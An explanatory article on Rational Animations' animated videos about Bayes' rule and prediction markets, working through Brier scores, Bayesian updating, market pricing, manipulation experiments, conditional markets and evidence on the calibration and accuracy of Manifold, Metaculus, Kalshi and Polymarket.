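# Rational Animations' videos on forecasting, prediction markets and Bayesian reasoning

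## The channel and its video on Bayes' rule

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that makes animated films about rationality, effective altruism and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Rationality here means forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. A scriptwriter who goes by the name Writer started the channel with his girlfriend in February 2021. In *Introducing Rational Animations*, Writer (2021) said the long-term mission was to bring these ideas to a broader audience through high-quality animated videos. At the time, he did everything except the animation and graphics, including the narration. On LessWrong, a discussion site for the rationality community, Writer describes himself as the channel's "head writer and helmsman".

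The account predates the project and includes videos from Writer's adolescence, several of them about Minecraft. He kept them up because most of his early audience came from them. OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* put the channel at 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views in August 2026. About a sixth of those views came from one of the old uploads, a video of Conway's Game of Life.

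The channel received its first outside money in April 2021, a $30,000 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the fund manager Buck Shlegeris wrote that the channel's videos were "nowhere near as well-made" as those of Robert Miles, who makes videos on AI safety. He thought the channel would most likely never produce much strong content. He approved the grant anyway, because the founders were dedicated and wanted feedback, and because they would learn video production even if the channel failed. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had begun supporting the channel by November 2021, later provided far more. It recommended a $1 million grant for animation costs, and then, as its *Rational Animations video animation costs* records, €2.74 million (about $2.98 million) over two years.

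Five of the films teach or apply ways of putting numbers on uncertainty:

| Film | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "How To Systematically Approach Truth - Bayes' Rule" | mid-2021 to mid-2022 | how evidence should change a probability |
| First film on prediction markets | 2021 | betting markets whose prices serve as probabilities |
| "Predicting the future with the power of the Internet (and pissing off Rob Miles)" | 15 December 2023 | the betting site Manifold and its accuracy |
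| Film on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts | before 31 May 2025 | dating human-level AI by analogies with biology |
| "When will AI automate all mental work, and how fast?" | 31 May 2025 | Tom Davidson's economic model of AI progress |

The 2023 and 2025 titles come from the LessWrong posts that announced the films. Another title, "Prediction markets: can betting be good for the world?", may belong to the 2021 film, although a bibliography entry, Rational Animations' *Prediction markets* (2023), lists it as the title of the December 2023 film. A video of that name runs for thirteen and a half minutes, and the 2023 script, at about a thousand words, seems too short to fill that time.

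### Degrees of belief, and how to score them

Bayesians use "probability" for a person's degree of belief, which philosophers also call credence. 1000-Word Philosophy (2022) explains the idea with a playing card lying face down. Four of the 52 cards are aces, so a reasonable person starts with a credence of 7.7% that the card is an ace. The person then sees ten other cards, none of them an ace. The card on the table hasn't changed, but four aces now remain among 42 unseen cards, so the credence should rise to 9.5%.

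One outcome can hardly show that a credence of 70% was wrong, since even a correct 70% forecast leaves a 30% chance that the event won't happen. A long run of forecasts can reveal such errors. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen.

Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the days when rain is likely from the days when it isn't. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and these forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella.

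The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.09.

The score also rewards honesty. If someone believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

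and this is smallest when q equals p. Shading a forecast up to look bold, or down to look careful, costs points on average. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) makes the same point in the technical vocabulary: the rule is "strictly proper". Its example needs a conversion, though. A forecast of 75% for an event that happens scores 0.125 there, where the definition above gives 0.0625. The older version of the score adds the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every result on a yes-or-no question and makes the scale run from 0 to 2.

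### The film and the rule

The Bayes film, *How to systematically approach truth*, lasts 19 minutes and 8 seconds. A copy of its listing saved on 29 June 2024 shows 110,000 views and an age of two years. YouTube rounds ages down, so the film came out between mid-2021 and mid-2022. *Relevant videos*, a page for a UMass Dartmouth mathematics course, includes it among the recommended explanations of Bayes' theorem.

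No transcript or description of the film has turned up, so the examples below do not come from it. The channel has mentioned the film's content only once since, in the 2025 script, where Liu and Writer refer viewers to the film for the point that guessing the inputs to a model usually works better than guessing the final answer.

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then

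P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / (P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H))

P(H) is the prior, the probability before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, by which P(H | E) is the share of cases with E in which H also holds. The numerator is the probability of H and E together, and the denominator is the total probability of E, whether or not H holds.

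Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* works through a medical example. Of the patients who come for screening, 20% have a disease. The test is positive for 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. Among 100 patients, 20 are ill and 18 of them test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of them test positive. So 18 of the 42 patients who test positive are ill, which means a patient with a positive result has a 43% chance of having the disease. People who look only at the 90% expect a much higher figure because they forget how many patients are healthy, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

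The same calculation is quicker in odds:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The odds of illness start at 1 to 4. A positive result is three times as likely from an ill patient as from a healthy one (90% against 30%), so the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3 in 7, or 43% again. Using odds makes it easy to add evidence. A second positive, from a test whose errors are independent of the first's, raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the first test had come back negative, the likelihood ratio would have been 10% to 70%, and the chance of illness would have dropped to about 3%.

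The rule can settle an argument even without numbers. Arbital borrows an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage so far, and that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But a few months without sabotage were more likely if there were no saboteurs than if saboteurs were waiting. The likelihood ratio was therefore below 1, and the lack of sabotage should have made Warren less suspicious, if only slightly.

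### Whether it brings people nearer the truth

The film's title refers to a systematic approach to truth, and at least one early viewer had wanted the channel to be more rigorous. In June 2021, under Writer's introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter michaelchen said he had enjoyed the films on Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy. But he objected to another, "If You Want to Find Truth You Need to Step Into Cringe", because its only evidence was that admitting to an embarrassing hobby is embarrassing. He thought this had little to do with truths about the outside world. Since the channel called itself rational, he wanted every video to have "rigorous rational arguments", and he advised showing scripts to outsiders first. Writer thanked him and changed the titles of the first two animated films. Another commenter worried that effective altruism would inherit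 rationality's enemies. This exchange came before the Bayes film, if the stored listing is right about the film's age.

A large experiment has tested whether instruction in probability improves people's judgment. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, ran it as part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, from September 2011 to April 2013. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until a question closed. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability. The probability training took about 45 minutes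 and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect.

Probability training modestly improved accuracy. On the doubled Brier scale, someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50. In the first year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.44 for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 for those made in its last. Trained people working alone averaged 0.40 and 0.29. Across both years, their scores were 6 to 10% lower than those of the untrained.

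In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in a question's first week (0.40 against 0.38), better midway through, and no differently at the end. The gap between the "superforecasters" and everyone else was much wider. The superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, whom the project put together in elite teams, and they scored 0.25 in the first week and 0.07 in the last.

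Random assignment makes the training effect credible, and the effect remained when Mellers and colleagues allowed for how early and how often people forecast. It is less clear how far this result applies to a YouTube film. The volunteers all had degrees and had completed about two hours of tests to join. The training module included questions to check their understanding, and a leader board then showed them their scores. Viewers of a film are not screened, questioned or scored. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), the project's four-year follow-up, reviews earlier attempts to cure biases. It ranks plain instruction as the cheapest and least effective method, and gives more credit to practice with feedback. Watching a 19-minute film should probably help less than doing 45 minutes of exercises.

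The training module dwelt more on looking up how often similar events happen, which is a way of choosing a prior, than on the multiplication in Bayes' rule. In a passage that Arbital quotes, Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and Dan Gardner write that many superforecasters know the theorem but "rarely crunch the numbers so explicitly". Instead, they revise their forecasts often and in proportion to the evidence. Arbital counts this as some evidence that understanding the rule helps, but the evidence is weak because people who are good with numbers are more likely to know the theorem and might forecast well without it.

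The rule is also open to an objection of principle, because it turns a prior into a posterior but does not supply the prior. If the patient above had a prior of 1% instead of 20%, the same positive test would give a posterior of about 3% instead of 43%, and a prior of zero would stay at zero regardless of the evidence.

The rule does not supply the list of hypotheses either, and the formula's denominator is correct only if the list covers every possibility. Arbital gives the example of a bathtub full of coins. Half are fair, a third land heads 25% of the time and a sixth land heads 75% of the time. Someone draws a coin, tosses heads, tails, heads, and correctly concludes that it is fair with probability 8 in 13. If the tub also held a coin that lands heads two times in three, and nobody knew, someone who drew that coin and kept tossing it would mistakenly become more and more certain that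 it was the 75% coin, even if they applied the rule correctly.

Bayesians can reasonably reply to objections about priors that evidence is often so strong that the starting point hardly matters. The essay *Strong evidence is common* gives the example of a person who says "I can juggle", which is massive evidence that they can. It says that being 50% sure you are in the top 1% of stock traders takes evidence of 200 to 1 (99 to 1 is actually enough), and that such evidence might be easy to get. If two people start at 1% and 50% and both see evidence of 1,000 to 1, they end at 91% and 99.9%. The essay also warns that working through the rule explicitly may pull people towards middling probabilities.

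A more modest defence is that rough numbers show which disagreements matter. Arbital describes a woman whose date had cancelled without explanation. From experience, she put the odds that he was worth meeting at 2 to 5, and she judged unsuitable men three times as likely to cancel like this. The cancellation therefore lowered the odds to 2 to 15, and she gave up on him. If she had started at even odds, she would still have ended at 1 to 3, so she did not need to agonise over the prior.

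The reply is weaker against the problem of a missing hypothesis, because more tosses only made the mistake about the coin worse. It also depends on having plenty of evidence. Juggling takes a minute to check, but likelihood ratios of 1,000 to 1 are hard to find when similar cases are few and the answer is decades away, as with the date of human-level AI. The choice of prior can then determine most of the result.

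## The 2021 video on prediction markets

Rational Animations' first video on prediction markets is most likely "Prediction markets: can betting be good for the world?". According to the script of its sequel, *Predicting the future with the power of the internet*, the first video explained how prediction markets work and how institutions might use them to make better decisions. The first video also mentioned Metaculus, a platform where users state probabilities directly instead of betting.

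In December 2021 Scott Alexander, who often writes about forecasting, recommended a "YouTube explainer" in a *Mantic Monday* post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He didn't name the video, but the date fits this one. One of his readers credited "an animated dog in a wizard hat" with finally explaining the subject, and the channel's mascot is a dog. Another reader said the video covers conditional markets, using the example of whether a new park would increase tourism.

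Alexander called the video "pretty good" and planned to send it to anyone who wanted a short explanation. But he thought it overrated markets relative to traditional forecasters, because it focused on markets beating forecasters in 2008. He also thought it underrated how well markets resist people who try to skew prices.

### How trading sets the price

A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens, and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. Together they always pay $1, so an exchange can create a pair without risk whenever one person offers 65 cents for Yes and another offers 35 cents for No. At those prices, someone who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 10 cents by buying Yes, and someone who puts it at 50% expects to gain 15 cents by buying No. Only a person who thinks the chance is exactly 65% has no reason to trade, which is why people read the price as a probability.

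Traders in small markets often have no one to bet against, so some sites use an automated market maker, a program that always offers both Yes and No shares. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes a common rule for these programs. If the program holds y Yes shares and n No shares, the price of Yes is n/(n + y), and every sale must leave the product of y and n unchanged.

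Suppose the program starts with 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, so the price of Yes is 50 cents, and a trader spends $25 on Yes. The program turns the $25 into 25 new pairs, which brings it to 125 of each. It then gives the trader 45 Yes shares, which leaves it with 80, because 80 × 125 equals the original 100 × 100. The trader has paid about 56 cents a share, and the price is now 125/205, or 61 cents. If the trader believes the event has a 70% chance, the 45 shares are worth $31.50 to them, and buying more would be profitable until the price reached 70 cents. A cautious trader would stop earlier. Anyone who still believes the chance is 50% can now buy No for 39 cents, which pushes the price of Yes back down.

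Traders can collect a profit before the event happens. As NC State's *Prediction Markets and the Economics of Belief* points out, someone who buys at 65 cents can sell a few days later at 70. This rewards people for having information early as well as for being right.

Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* uses these incentives to argue that either a market is at least as good in the long run as the best expert, such as the election forecaster Nate Silver, or anyone can get rich by betting on Silver's numbers. If people bet on them, their purchases move the price to his forecast. The argument holds only if bettors can tell beforehand which expert is best and the bet is worth making. The second condition often fails for distant events. Alexander's 2021 post mentions a market on Futuur, a betting site, where the price implied a 17% chance of a Mars landing by 2024. He thought this was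 plainly too high, but a bet against it would have tied up the stake for three years to earn about 20%, in points rather than money.

The price is also not an average of traders' beliefs, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006. For example, traders with $70 in total might put the chance at 72%, while others with $30 in total put it at 10%. If everyone stakes all their money, the market clears at 70 cents, with the first group buying 100 Yes shares and the second buying 100 No shares. The average belief, weighted by money, is only 53%.

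A crowd of traders can be unrepresentative without making the price wrong. Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed in 1992 that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price while most participants bet with the usual biases. They wanted to explain the accuracy of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a university project with a $500 limit per trader. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested the idea on trading records from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, for the month before the 2024 election. Men made up 86% of the traders, and half of all traders were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbourhood voted. Neighbourhood is a rough stand-in for a trader's own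 politics, but the pattern fits Forsythe's theory.

### Markets against other forecasters

The best-known evidence for markets comes from Iowa. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa prices with 964 polls from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004, and the market was closer to the final vote 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected in the same year that the comparison was unfair, because a poll records how people would vote today, while a price forecasts how they will vote on election day. When they used past campaigns to turn polls into forecasts, those forecasts did better than the market. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) draws the same distinction between asking who will win and asking whom people will vote for. A fair test would therefore compare a market with a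 model built on polls, or with the combined probability estimates of a group of people.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues ran the most direct test of pooling, as part of the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to "prediction polls", where forecasters stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Over 261 questions, the market price was more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But polls of forecasters working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for its tendency to sit too close to 50%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions, when a bettor would have waited longest for a payout. Metaculus, which the film mentioned alongside markets, works much more like the polls.

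In elections since 2008, prediction markets have sometimes beaten poll-based forecasts and sometimes done worse. On election day in 2020, Donald Trump's chance of winning was as high as 40% on the exchange PredictIt and 33% on Betfair, according to Every, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight gave him 10%. He lost, so those forecasts earn Brier scores of 0.16, 0.11 and 0.01. Across that year's other contracts, however, Crane and a co-author found that PredictIt beat FiveThirtyEight wherever the result was in doubt, as Crane and Strumpf recount. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have profited only on near-certain contracts, where fees and betting limits kept prices below their proper level.

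In 2024 the markets did better. Crane and Strumpf averaged daily Brier scores over roughly the last month of the campaign:

| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (market) | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi (market) | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt (market, $850 limit) | 0.219 | – | – | – |
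| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers a single event. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5%, while the models stayed near 50%. Had Harris won, the same forecasts would have scored about 0.35 for Polymarket and 0.25 for the models. The battleground states add less evidence than seven independent events would, because Trump won all seven and state results tend to move together. Crane and Strumpf also calculated what a trader would have earned by betting on each model's numbers against Kalshi's prices. On the presidency, the trader would have lost 92 to 100 cents of every dollar staked, but this result also depends on Trump's win.

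The markets' lead shrinks or disappears in the Senate and House columns, which cover more separate contests. Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight were nearly level on the Senate. FiveThirtyEight was clearly better in the House districts, where a trader who followed its forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar. The House contracts opened only six days before the election and attracted $236,000 in total, compared with $10 million for the Senate races. Crane and Strumpf attribute the House result to the lack of money, though they concede that the sample is too small to rule out bad luck.

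Forecasts of things other than elections can often be tested more times. Crane and Strumpf cite Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), who found that Kalshi's prices predict US inflation and unemployment figures at least as well as Bloomberg's survey of economists. Alexander's first complaint still seems right. Markets with plenty of money in them are about as accurate as the best alternatives and sometimes more accurate, but one election in which they were more accurate is poor evidence that they usually are.

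### How well markets resist manipulation

People have long tried to manipulate prediction market prices. In the early twentieth century, American politicians bet on themselves so that they would look likely to win. In 2003 the US government cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market after critics warned, among other things, that terrorists might trade to distract attention from their real targets.

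The usual defence is that when a manipulator pushes a price away from its proper level, other traders can profit by betting against the manipulator. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has worked on prediction markets since 1988, went further with Ryan Oprea in 2009. They argued that a manipulator can even improve accuracy, because the chance to take the manipulator's money gives other people a reason to get informed.

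Early experiments supported the defence. Colin Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within around 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf then made 15 bets in two linked Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election, too few to detect a small effect that lasts for weeks.

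Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger trial between December 2023 and April 2024. They took 817 markets on the betting site Manifold and randomly chose to push each price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5, or leave it alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week. But after 60 days, prices were still higher in the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. A follow-up in markets where traders used a currency they could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

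Their model suggests why the correction stops short. In a simulation with 11 traders of widely differing opinions, a push from 50% to 55% faded by only about 40%, because the traders didn't have enough money to reverse it. With more traders, more of the push faded. Less of it faded if traders revised their beliefs towards the market price, and none of it faded if they trusted the price completely. In line with this, real markets with more traders were harder to move, and so were those whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could check the price against an outside estimate.

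These markets were tiny, though, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. They also suspect the effects of their trades lasted partly because a 5-point change was small enough to look plausible.

Attempts to manipulate big markets have cost far more. In the two weeks before the 2012 US election, one trader on the exchange Intrade lost about $4 million betting on Mitt Romney. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi, who found the trader in the records, thought manipulation was a likely motive. In 2024, a single trader used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's during that period, but they don't estimate how much of the gap this trader caused. Sethi at first suggested that the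 trader was manipulating the market, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, when the trader's identity and motive became known.

Alexander's second complaint is therefore fair only for large markets, where even $30 million may have shifted the price by just a couple of points. In a small market, a few dollars can distort the price for two months, and an institution that opened a market on its own decisions would probably get a small one.

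### Conditional markets and the new park

The film's park example needs two markets, one on whether tourism will rise if the town builds the park and one on whether it will rise if the town doesn't. When the town decides, the market whose condition failed returns everyone's stakes, and the other runs as normal. If the first price is 70% and the second 50%, that doesn't necessarily mean the park would raise the chance of more tourism by 20 points.

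A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised a problem with traders' incentives. Suppose a share in the first market costs 70 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 90. In an ordinary market the expected gain is 20 cents on 70, or about 29%. But if the park has only a 10% chance of going ahead, then nine times out of ten the trader gets the 70 cents back. The expected return falls to about 3%, although the trader does the same research and ties up the same money. Traders will therefore do little to correct prices for unlikely options, even though an institution might most want advice on an option it would not otherwise choose.

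The commenter proposed a remedy. A trader pays 10 cents for a claim that is worth $1 if the town builds the park, and immediately spends that dollar in the conditional market. At 70 cents a share, the dollar buys 1.43 shares, which the trader values at $1.29 if the park goes ahead. The chance of that is 10%, so the expected value is 12.9 cents on a 10-cent stake, and the return is back to 29%. But the trader now loses the whole stake 91% of the time, and also needs the price of the park claim to be right.

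Even perfectly accurate conditional prices can mislead a council that wants to know what a park would cause, because they reflect only what tends to accompany one. Suppose the local economy is equally likely to boom or slump, and tourism rises in 80% of booms and 20% of slumps, whether or not there is a park. The council builds the park in 90% of booms, when it has money, and in 10% of slumps. Booms then make up 90% of the cases with a park and 10% of the cases without one, so tourism rises 74% of the time with a park and 26% of the time without one. Traders who knew all this would price the two markets at 74 and 26 cents, although the park has no effect on tourism.

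Hanson replies that this distortion arises when the people who decide know something relevant that the traders don't. In the example, once traders know there is a boom, both prices go to 80 cents and the false gap disappears. He recommends letting insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision shortly beforehand so that prices can reflect the latest information, and making a small share of decisions at random. These measures should help, but they depend on the decision-makers' knowledge reaching the market. Counting bets only when the choice was random offers a firmer guarantee, since the economy then can't influence who gets a park, but it would make the commenter's problem much worse. If 5% of decisions were random and half of those led to a park, the 29% return would shrink to 0.7%.

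Hanson wants to use such markets to run governments. Under his proposal, futarchy, people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs", a slogan quoted in the Tony Blair Institute's *Prediction Worth Testing*. Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law if conditional markets priced welfare higher with it than without it. The institute thinks futarchy deserves trials but notes that it hasn't been widely used in the two decades since Hanson proposed it. Alexander also still wants markets that could guide policy. In a later *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, he listed questions he would like markets to answer, such as how much looser building rules would lower rents. Some were conditional, some would take many years and some were hard to settle. He complained that the industry had little reason to work on them while it could make so much from sports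 bets.

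## The 2023 video on Manifold and calibration

Rational Animations released its second film on prediction markets, "Predicting the future with the power of the Internet (and pissing off Rob Miles)", on 15 December 2023. The film is about Manifold, a site launched around the start of 2022 where users bet points called Mana. Any user can open a market, write the rules for settling it and later declare the result.

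The script Rational Animations published with the film starts with a market on whether the channel would reach 200,000 subscribers by the end of the year. The market stands at 90%, so a Yes share costs 90 cents. Writer explains that if prices are calibrated, about nine out of ten markets at 90% should resolve Yes, meaning that the event happens.

Writer then compares Manifold with Metaculus, which has no trading. Both use points, so they avoid the regulation that applies to betting with money. He raises the objection that people who can win only points have less reason to be careful, but answers that in practice points "work well enough to produce calibrated probabilities".

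His main evidence is a check by Vincent Luczkow, a Manifold user. In October 2022, Luczkow took all of the site's yes-or-no markets and recorded each one's probability halfway through its life. He then worked out how often the markets at 10% resolved Yes, how often those at 20% did, and so on. The points on his graph lie almost exactly on the line of perfect calibration. The script gives no sample size for this check or for a June 2023 update that "looks even better".

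Writer concludes that Manifold is "a real-life crystal ball", except that it shows probabilities, and that people could consult it instead of reading the news. His one caveat is that markets with little activity are usually less accurate. Manifold's own figures support this caveat. On its *Calibration* page, Manifold uses only questions with at least 15 traders and reports that calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders.

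### Problems with checking at the midpoint

In 2026 a LessWrong user repeated the check on a larger scale. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* covers the site's resolved yes-or-no markets, except those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. Prices were too high on average, by about 8 percentage points three days after a market opened, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point three days before the end. A good part of the overpricing probably comes from the 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved Yes.

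The author soon withdrew the post because a commenter had spotted a flaw. People watching a market can't tell when it has reached its midpoint because they don't know when it will resolve. Selecting prices by a date that depends on the outcome can make good forecasts look bad.

Suppose a market is open on whether a rocket will launch this year. The only launch window is 1 June, and the chance of a launch is 50%, so the price correctly stays at 50% until then. If the rocket launches, the market resolves Yes at once, and its midpoint was in mid-March, when the price was 50%. If it doesn't, the price drops to zero but the market stays open until December, so its midpoint is in July. Across many such markets, every one priced at 50% at its midpoint would resolve Yes, even though the prices were right every day.

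Luczkow's check probably has the same problem, since Manifold replaces a market's planned closing date with the actual one when the market resolves early. The distortion makes prices look too low, so it could have hidden some overestimation. The week-long minimum in the 2026 check has the opposite effect, because it removes markets where the event happened within days.

Writer mentions two other methods, which also have problems. One averages the price over a market's life. The rocket markets would fail that test too, because those averaging 50% would always resolve Yes and those averaging 21% never would. The other method uses the price at closing, when traders may already know the answer.

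### Why calibration is not accuracy

Even a perfect calibration graph would not mean that Manifold could reliably predict which events will happen. The two rain forecasters in the section on Bayes' rule were equally well calibrated, but the one who said 30% every day had a Brier score of 0.21, while the one who said 90% or 10% scored 0.09.

A standard way of splitting the Brier score shows where the difference comes from. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Then

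Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, so it equals 0.21 here because it rained on 30% of days. Both forecasters have zero calibration error, and the first also has zero discrimination. The second said 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, which gives a discrimination of 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12 and lowers the score to 0.09. Luczkow's graph shows only calibration error.

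Kalshi, the regulated US exchange, provides a real example. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) examines 347,373 Kalshi markets at their midpoints, when 88% of them were priced between 45 and 50 cents. That group was well calibrated, with an average price of 47.5 cents and a Yes resolution rate of 45.8%, but its prices predicted outcomes little better than a coin toss.

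The withdrawn Manifold post also measures how much the prices added. It compares the Brier score of the prices in each group of markets, such as those of similar length, with the score from always predicting the share of that group that resolved Yes. For markets that would last a year, prices were barely better than that constant guess three days after opening, but much better shortly before the end. The flaw in the selection of markets affects these results too, but it would be surprising if a year-long question were as easy to forecast on its third day as in its last week.

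Writer showcases a market on whether Donald Trump would be arrested before 2024. Trump was arrested, and Writer says an early probability of 30–40% would have surprised anyone who hadn't followed the story. A forecast of 35% for an event that happens scores 0.42, which is worse than the score for a forecast of 50% but much better than the 0.90 for a forecast of 5%. The relevant comparison depends on what other forecasters were saying at the time, so a better test gives several forecasters the same questions.

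### Play money against real money

Servan-Schreiber, who runs the play-money market Hypermind, has studied the question for more than twenty years. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), which he wrote with three colleagues, compared forecasts of American football games in the 2003–04 season from TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The two did equally well. Both also entered a contest against 1,947 individual forecasters. Servan-Schreiber recalls in Jewish World Review that NewsFutures finished sixth and TradeSports eighth.

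The researchers suggested that two effects might cancel out. Real money gives people a better reason to look for information. But anyone can bring real money to a market, including rich people who predict badly, whereas play money may go mostly to those who have already predicted well.

NewsFutures was Servan-Schreiber's own company. Football games are also an easy case, because they have plenty of public statistics and a result within days. Other comparisons conflict, and at least one found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events outside sport. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* adds that most of this research reuses data from the same few sites, and that sites often define the same event differently.

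Servan-Schreiber's 2026 report extends the comparison to politics and economics, which make up most of Hypermind's 1,141 resolved markets. Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi after their results were reweighted to match Hypermind's mix of topics. But the questions weren't the same, and the Polymarket and Kalshi samples had only 259 and 183 markets, so Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three are in the same range. Hypermind also shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders and doesn't give more points to people who run out.

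Manifold is more generous with its play money, Mana. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a 2024 critique by a regular user, lists ways to gain Mana without forecasting well. Users could buy it, earn it by asking popular questions, or bet that they would complete a task and then complete it. Until shortly before the critique, they could also turn Mana into donations to charity, so Writer slightly understated its value when he called it "mere internet points" under the film's announcement. Hypermind's record supports his view that people will forecast well without betting their own money, but it doesn't show that Manifold's version of play money works as well.

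### The same questions on different sites

Manifold and Metaculus both use points, so comparing them mainly tests the market against a different way of combining opinions. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, by a Metaculus employee, covers 64 questions that a program had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Metaculus had the better time-averaged Brier score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and did better on 48 of the questions. But Metaculus had many more forecasters on these questions, and some of the Manifold markets had hardly any traders. Many of the questions were also about the war in Ukraine, so their results weren't independent.

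The second comparison, from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), is harder to explain by a lack of traders. In January 2023, about 3,300 readers gave probabilities for 50 possible events that year. Manifold opened markets on the same events, and a typical market had around 150 traders. Manifold would have ranked in the 89th percentile of contestants, compared with the 95th for the plain average of all participants and the 99.5th for Metaculus. Scott Alexander noted that the median guess of 150 random participants would have beaten Manifold's markets. "The market mechanism seems to be subtracting value," he wrote, and he invited someone to check.

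Manifold was about a year old when the contest began, and its best traders may not yet have had enough Mana to move prices. Still, in the script, Writer mentions Metaculus mostly as a way around the law and presents Manifold as the proper market. On these two tests, viewers would have gotten better forecasts from Metaculus.

In 2025, wasabipesto's *Calibration City* published a larger comparison, which matched 931 markets from Manifold, Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket by question. Kalshi came first by only a few percent. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, and Metaculus did best on science. Manifold ranked low enough that Austin Chen, one of its founders, said he was "slightly peeved", though he gave the project another $5,000.

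### What a price means on Kalshi and Polymarket

Real-money markets have grown and now provide much more data than Luczkow had. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to test whether a given price corresponds to the same probability in every kind of market. Le converts prices to odds and finds the power to which the odds must be raised to match the actual outcomes. A power of 1 indicates good calibration, while a power above 1 indicates that prices are too close to 50%.

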